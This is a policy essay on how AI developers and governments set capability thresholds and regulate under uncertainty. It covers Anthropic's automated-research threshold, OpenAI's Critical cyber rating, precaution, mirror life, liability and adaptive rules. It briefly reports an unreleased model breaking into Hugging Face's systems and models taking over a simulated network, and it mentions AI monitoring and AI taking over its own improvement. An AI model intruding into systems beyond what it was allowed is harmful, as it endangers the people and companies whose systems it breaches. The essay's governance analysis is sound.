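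Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. For the second, the automation of research must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

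Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, two years' progress makes it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). An 18-fold improvement is only about 1.3 years' progress, even though 18 is twice 9.

Anthropic has changed this definition repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept overall progress steady. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change is arguably reasonable, since steady progress is not a runaway loop, but a shortage can end suddenly, and by then the company would have had the dangerous ability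 for some time without crossing its threshold.

The evidence has been as contentious as the definition. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report from the same month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the risk. The report also neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

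METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

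That range straddles Anthropic's threshold of two. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already significantly helping researchers by 2025, the baseline was too fast and the true acceleration was greater than METR's figure.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy if the danger is that AI development speeds up, but it means the public must take the conclusion on trust.

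Anthropic's public statements were more definite than its private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private report that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

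On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold.

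The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Acting on a forecast also makes sense here, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. If new models take six months to build and test, a company that waits for their scores learns how fast its research was going six months earlier. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

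Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and outside review of any risk report from which the company removes important information. The policy commits Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

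Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause doesn't by itself stop Anthropic's own researchers from using new models, and the feedback loop depends on that internal use.

### A "Critical" rating for hacking

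OpenAI had to make a similar decision much faster in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework did not specify them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial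 and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since supported the Critical rating. Its 1 December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), found that both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses for the models to find. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

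The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test shows what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how often criminals would succeed against a company with an alert security team. Even so, it is much more direct evidence than anyone has for biological weapons, because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one and testers can let a model attack it repeatedly without hurting anybody.

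OpenAI sells the models despite the rating, but with safeguards. Public safety therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which a capability threshold does not measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

### From company policies to public rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the companies' approach a way to comply with the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must write a framework that covers at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they must define tiers based on a model's abilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must also explain why they consider the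 remaining risk acceptable and send the Commission a report on each model. Providers still set their own tiers, but they must justify them to the Commission, which can question and fine them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards but lets them choose both. They must follow the framework they publish and explain any important change within 30 days. A company that ignores its own published rules can therefore face a penalty, which was not the case when frameworks were entirely voluntary. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer commitments, which they are less likely to break.

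A developer's legally binding document may be less well known than its main safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework for both California and the EU code, and it only partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. To know whether a promise is enforceable, one has to check which document contains it.

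The federal government has relied on testing before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

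Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the administration's system amounts to licensing in practice. Officials can act quickly under such a system, and unlike the companies they have no product to sell. But The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead officials to have a model withdrawn, whereas they can read a company's thresholds and complain about them.

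### Quick to act, free to rewrite

Capability thresholds have led companies to act without an estimate of how likely an attack was and, in some cases, before any law required it. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards more than two months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and more than seven months before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra within a day. A regulator who had to show that an attack was likely would have struggled to justify either step. Companies also see their models first and can change their rules as they learn. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in three years, more often than any legislature could.

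Some of those revisions are the main evidence against leaving the matter to companies. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one made little difference. That may well be right, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it will struggle to persuade people that the timing was innocent.

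The change of February 2026 mattered more, because Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises only to try to get the industry-wide measures adopted. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Each company's restraint therefore depends partly on what it believes about the others, and each has a commercial reason to believe that they will not wait.

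This argument is hard to dismiss, but it is an argument for public rules, and Anthropic largely accepts that. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such laws would also bind his competitors, which is the purpose of the proposal and a reason to read it critically.

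Better tests would help whoever sets the thresholds, but abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Outside reviewers also depend on the companies for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it did neither. Anthropic has since begun to give evaluators access closer to what its own employees have. But under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, whatever the reviewers conclude.

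## Rules that do not depend on a risk estimate

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, though neither knew how likely it was. Environmental lawyers call this precaution, and they have argued about it since the 1980s. Governments can also regulate in other ways that seem to work without an estimate of probability. They can make whoever causes harm pay for it, supervise a company regardless of what it builds, give people rights they can enforce in court, or write rules that change as evidence arrives.

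### Weak and strong precaution

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the 1998 Wingspread conference. In their version, authorities should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

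Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a minister may not ignore a suspected poison just because the proof is incomplete, but may still decide that acting would cost too much. The Wingspread version requires the minister to take some action.

In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission said authorities could invoke the principle when scientists had identified a possible harm but could not assess the risk with enough certainty. Any measure had to be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and based on the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Authorities had to review the measure as new evidence arrived, and could assign responsibility for producing that evidence.

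The EU followed roughly this course with neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. It restricted three of them in 2013 because they seemed to harm bees. The European Food Safety Authority then reviewed the evidence and confirmed in 2018 that most uses put bees at risk, and the EU banned all outdoor use. Provisional precaution suits this problem because scientists can expose bees to an insecticide and count how many die, but they cannot run a similar experiment with a pandemic.

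In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio notes that EU judges treat precaution as a general principle of EU law, but lawmakers apply it far more readily to ecology than to digital technology. She finds the AI Act contradictory because it recognises that AI is unpredictable but relies on categories and standards that "assume knowability and control".

### The charge that precaution forbids everything

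Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues that strong precaution forbids every option, including inaction. A government that rejects nuclear power because a reactor might melt down may burn more coal, which also kills people and warms the climate. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to rule out an option, it rules out both nuclear power and coal. Weak precaution avoids this problem, but critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

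In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the "dilemma objection" and finds most replies to it inadequate. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the evidence that a precaution is itself harmful may also reach that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection is taking a precaution, even if the practice breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria.

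His own reply relies on proportionality, and in particular on consistency. A regulator first decides how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is needed, to justify a given precaution, and then applies the same standard to the precaution itself. If the precaution fails that standard, the regulator must change the precaution or choose another standard.

Suppose a rule prohibits anything with a plausible mechanism for causing a global catastrophe. It might also prohibit a ban on making bird flu more transmissible, since the ban's opponents can describe a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to stop. A narrower ban that still permitted some of the research might be allowed. This seems to answer the objection that the rule is incoherent, but people can still disagree about how much evidence of a mechanism to require. A rule that requires only a theoretical mechanism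 will prohibit much more than one that requires evidence from animal experiments.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is also less trivial in law than in philosophy, because authorities have sometimes waited for proof of harm before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, whose danger authorities disregarded until scientists had proved the link with lung disease, by which time it was often too late.

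### When to plan for the worst case

Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. A regulator can apply maximin without knowing any probabilities, but the rule can be absurdly cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, a regulator following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

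The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end unacceptably;
- the threat is realistic.

Buying insurance often meets these conditions. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision easy, so most other rules would give the same answer, and that real policy usually involves harder trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses practices from navigation to argue that precaution takes many forms, and that these forms can't be ranked from weak to strong.

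Precautionary rules can also contradict each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. In his example, the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to animals a value of −5.

| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
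|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing because its worst result, −12, is better than the worst result of treating the lake, −17. Minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities, compares each result with the best possible result in the same column. Doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than treating the lake, while treating it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret selects treatment. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary.

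In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) offers an alternative rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest. One version squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. Suppose an activity has a 99 per cent chance of a result worth 100 and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0. Its ordinary expected value is 99, but its weighted value is 0.99² × 100, or about 98. Under this rule, a ban that guaranteed 98.5 would be better than allowing the activity, but one that guaranteed 90 would not. Buchak thinks policymakers whose decisions affect future people should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be, because they cannot know those people's attitudes to risk.

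This is more sensible than maximin because it takes the cost of the precaution into account. But it requires the 1 per cent estimate, so it only helps a regulator who has a probability and wants to be careful. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that caution about bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities.

### Mirror life

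Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed DNA. Scientists can already make small mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, suggests that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

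In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, without compelling evidence that it would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists compared it to "an invasive species with few natural predators" (Axios, 2024, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*).

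Some of the signatories had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to design mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. These scientists argued for stopping their own project, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation for the warning. The molecular biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, mostly wanted their research to resume.

The main dissenter is Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create dangerous organisms but argues that limits on basic research are premature. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in a cell, and is still years from finishing. A whole mirror bacterium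 would need hundreds or thousands of components. Its complex sugars would have less uniform handedness, so it might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do.

Gardiner's conditions help to locate the disagreement.

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | More transmissible bird flu |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met | Met |
| Other gains matter little | Mostly met, if scientists can still make mirror molecules | Disputed, because the research might help against natural pandemics |
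| Other options could end unacceptably | Met, if the warning is right | Met |
| The threat is realistic | Disputed | Met |

Banning the bird flu research does not guarantee a tolerable worst case, since a natural pandemic could still happen. Doing without mirror life, however, would leave the world about as safe as it is now and give up fairly little. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the US government had spent little on the field.

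The case for banning the organism is therefore good, even if Zhu is right that it is a distant prospect. Precursors are harder to judge. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs, but it might also be a step towards a mirror cell. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, says "we should not restrict research too early".

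Zhu proposes that governments could wait to restrict mirror research until scientists have assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Scientists have not yet done this, and a mirror cell should be much harder to make. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) replies that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might already be too late to contain. Scientists might also convert an ordinary cell into a mirror one step by step, although Zhu sees too little evidence that this would work. Even if an assembled ordinary cell does come first, waiting for it is safe only if governments can then act before someone makes a mirror cell, and the US government took nearly 15 years to get from the 2011 dispute over bird flu to its current policy.

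That policy, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition, which is in a footnote, refers to organisms, so it does not expressly cover work like Zhu's. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The US government also refuses to fund life sciences research in China, while Kalra and colleagues want scientific cooperation with China to come first. A funding ban in one country cannot guarantee the minimum that maximin requires, because a mirror bacterium could spread worldwide wherever it was made.

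Scientists and officials elsewhere have mostly issued statements. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while the main British research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

### Making somebody pay

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Officials do not need to predict the harm, because the company has a reason to look for dangers itself.

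Liability has worked in biotechnology when the harm was financial and easy to trace. In 2006, American officials announced that traces of an unapproved genetically modified rice had entered the food supply. Nobody found a danger to health, but foreign buyers turned away American rice and its price fell. The inserted gene identified the rice as Bayer's, and in 2011 the company agreed to pay up to $750 million in total to about 11,000 farmers.

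The incentive weakens when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger.

Governments can require insurance to close this gap, but they have rarely required enough for a catastrophe. Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit and required ¥120 billion of cover for a large power station. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, compensation exceeded ¥10 trillion, so the required cover was only about 1 per cent of that sum. The state had to finance the operator so that it could pay.

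An insurer also needs a probability to set a premium, so compulsory insurance only passes the job of estimating the risk to insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Regulators can learn from an insurer's refusal, but a law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on the activity.

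The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They generally let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. National governments can remove this defence in some cases. Where the defence remains, victims bear the losses that result from ignorance in Stirling's sense.

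In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose another way to make private firms find the dangers. Governments would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods. Europe's system for medical devices is similar in that manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that check them. One such body approved the French company PIP, which turned out in 2010 to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Hadfield and Clark want governments to judge private regulators by their results, which should help with fraud, but no government could tell in time whether a private regulator was keeping the risk of a pandemic low enough.

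### Supervising the company

Entity-based regulation applies to an organisation because of its size or spending, regardless of the properties of each product. Its proponents in AI argue that a developer's most dangerous work may involve models it never sells, and that training compute poorly predicts what models can do. Supervisors could examine a large developer's security, internal use of AI and treatment of whistleblowers before anyone knew which model was dangerous.

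Part of the US policy on pathogen research does not depend on a risk estimate. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research and report dangerous work that others fund. A single federal grant therefore gives officials some information about life sciences research across a whole university.

Financial regulators have used this kind of rule for longer. After the financial crisis, American officials gained the power to put large non-bank companies under stricter supervision, and they were not supposed to need an estimate of how likely a company was to get into financial trouble. One of these companies, GE Capital, sold most of its business and left stricter supervision in 2016, so the rule did reduce the danger it was aimed at. In the same year, MetLife, an insurance company, persuaded a judge to overturn its designation for stricter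 supervision, partly because officials had not made such an estimate.

Size is also a proxy for risk, and it can be a poor one. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for strict supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion, when it failed in March 2023, but the government still invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect its depositors. A revenue test for AI developers could miss Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

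### Rights that people can enforce

A rights-based rule gives people entitlements that do not depend on how often a system makes mistakes. Under the EU's 2018 data protection law, as Hadfield and Clark summarise it, organisations that make automated decisions about people must tell them so and explain the logic involved. Those people can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because outsiders could not properly check how the system worked. It did not need to know how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged. Critics object that the AI Act treats rights violations as risks to reduce, and the court's approach avoids that objection.

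Enforcing a right in court requires someone who knows enough to sue. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many parents did not know why officials had singled them out, and the scandal lasted for years before the government resigned over it in January 2021. Rights are also poorly suited to some dangers. A rejected job applicant can challenge a decision, but a person who fears becoming the victim of an engineered virus would first have to persuade a judge that the threat is real, which again raises the question of how probable it is.

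### Rules that change with the evidence

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) addresses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt the wrong rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier proposes deciding in advance what evidence will lead to what action. For instance, if a model gained a certain ability or a certain kind of incident occurred, an agency would automatically restrict access or suspend use. The agency would also review its rules every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges not having tested the framework.

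A trigger commits officials to a response before they come under pressure, but they still have to guess which sign will come first. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a trigger, and the company rewrote its definition several times as it approached the threshold.

Sunset clauses make a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. They are meant to remove rules that have stopped being useful, but renewal can become routine. Congress intended its terrorism insurance programme to end in 2005 and has extended it at least four times. The US pathogen policy requires only a review, at least every four years, so its ban continues if officials do nothing. When nobody has learned much about the risk, the choice between a review and a sunset clause determines whether the rule stays or lapses by default.

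In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a small scale under supervision, sometimes with looser rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the AI Act requires EU countries to provide them. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies entering the British sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but not much evidence about safety. A trial with 500 customers can reveal a fault that affects one in 50, but will probably miss one that affects one in 100,000. A sandbox would not suit a mirror bacterium, because even a small trial would itself be the dangerous event.

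Incident reporting has worked best in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes and near-misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. They have sent in more than two million reports. Flying produces many small failures for every crash, so investigators can learn from events that hurt nobody.

Even in aviation, officials can have the evidence and fail to act on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation authority estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second one crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. A rule that grounded the aircraft at a stated level of risk might have prevented the second crash, but only because officials had a risk estimate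 to compare with that level. AI has no comparable record yet, and Xavier notes that systematic data on how common and severe its harms are remain limited.

### Howell's case for redress

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. Because generative AI and the complicated settings where people use it keep changing, some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell wants rules for particular uses instead of generic ones, with ways of compensating people who are harmed, and suggests that insurance may be more constructive than risk management.

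Liability works well for ordinary mistakes. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Nobody had to classify the chatbot or estimate its error rate beforehand. The loss was small, the customer knew about it, and money could compensate him for it.

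Compensation works less well when harm is hard to detect, irreversible, or too large to pay for. An applicant may never learn that software rejected her unfairly, and a payment cannot bring back somebody who has died. If a mirror bacterium spread through ecosystems worldwide, no company could pay for the damage, and a court could not get the bacterium removed. Kalra and colleagues make this point about any policy that acts only after harm occurs.

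Howell is right that no rule can specifically prevent a harm nobody has imagined. But mirror life, an engineered pandemic and an AI attack on a power grid are cases of uncertainty, not ignorance, so this argument does not show that governments should wait for them to happen. Howell's approach suits AI products whose worst failures are limited and reversible, probably including most products on sale. To apply it, officials need to judge whether a failure would be reversible, which is often easier than judging how likely the failure is.

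### Harms that come from interaction

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that the problem is more fundamental than missing probabilities. On this view, risk is not a property of an AI system, because harm emerges from how models, companies, users and rules affect one another. Nobody can list such harms beforehand by examining systems one at a time. Companies also adapt to the rules, for example by splitting a product into parts that each avoid the strict tier, and this may move the harm somewhere less visible.

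Suppose five employers each use a CV-screening tool that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five employers. If the employers all use the same tool, and it always makes the same mistakes, one in ten is rejected by all five. Each tool has the same error rate and the same tier under the AI Act in both cases.

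Paz proposes that regulators map who depends on whom, simulate how people might respond to a rule, and keep revising it. These are sensible practices for an agency, but they impose no duty on companies. A simulation also includes only the reactions its designers thought of. Paz's claim that risk rules displace harm instead of reducing it needs evidence from particular markets, because rules can do some of both.

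One rule that needs no risk estimate is to limit how many important services depend on the same AI model, or at least to make somebody keep count. Another is to install a brake that responds to the state of the whole system, whatever the cause. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up within roughly half an hour. Regulators responded by automatically pausing trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast, which did not require them to predict which programs would interact badly next time.

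Those pauses later caused problems themselves. On 24 August 2015 there were more than 1,200 of them, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who could not see current prices for the shares found it harder to value the funds. Regulators and exchanges were later able to adjust the rules because the market had reopened the next morning.
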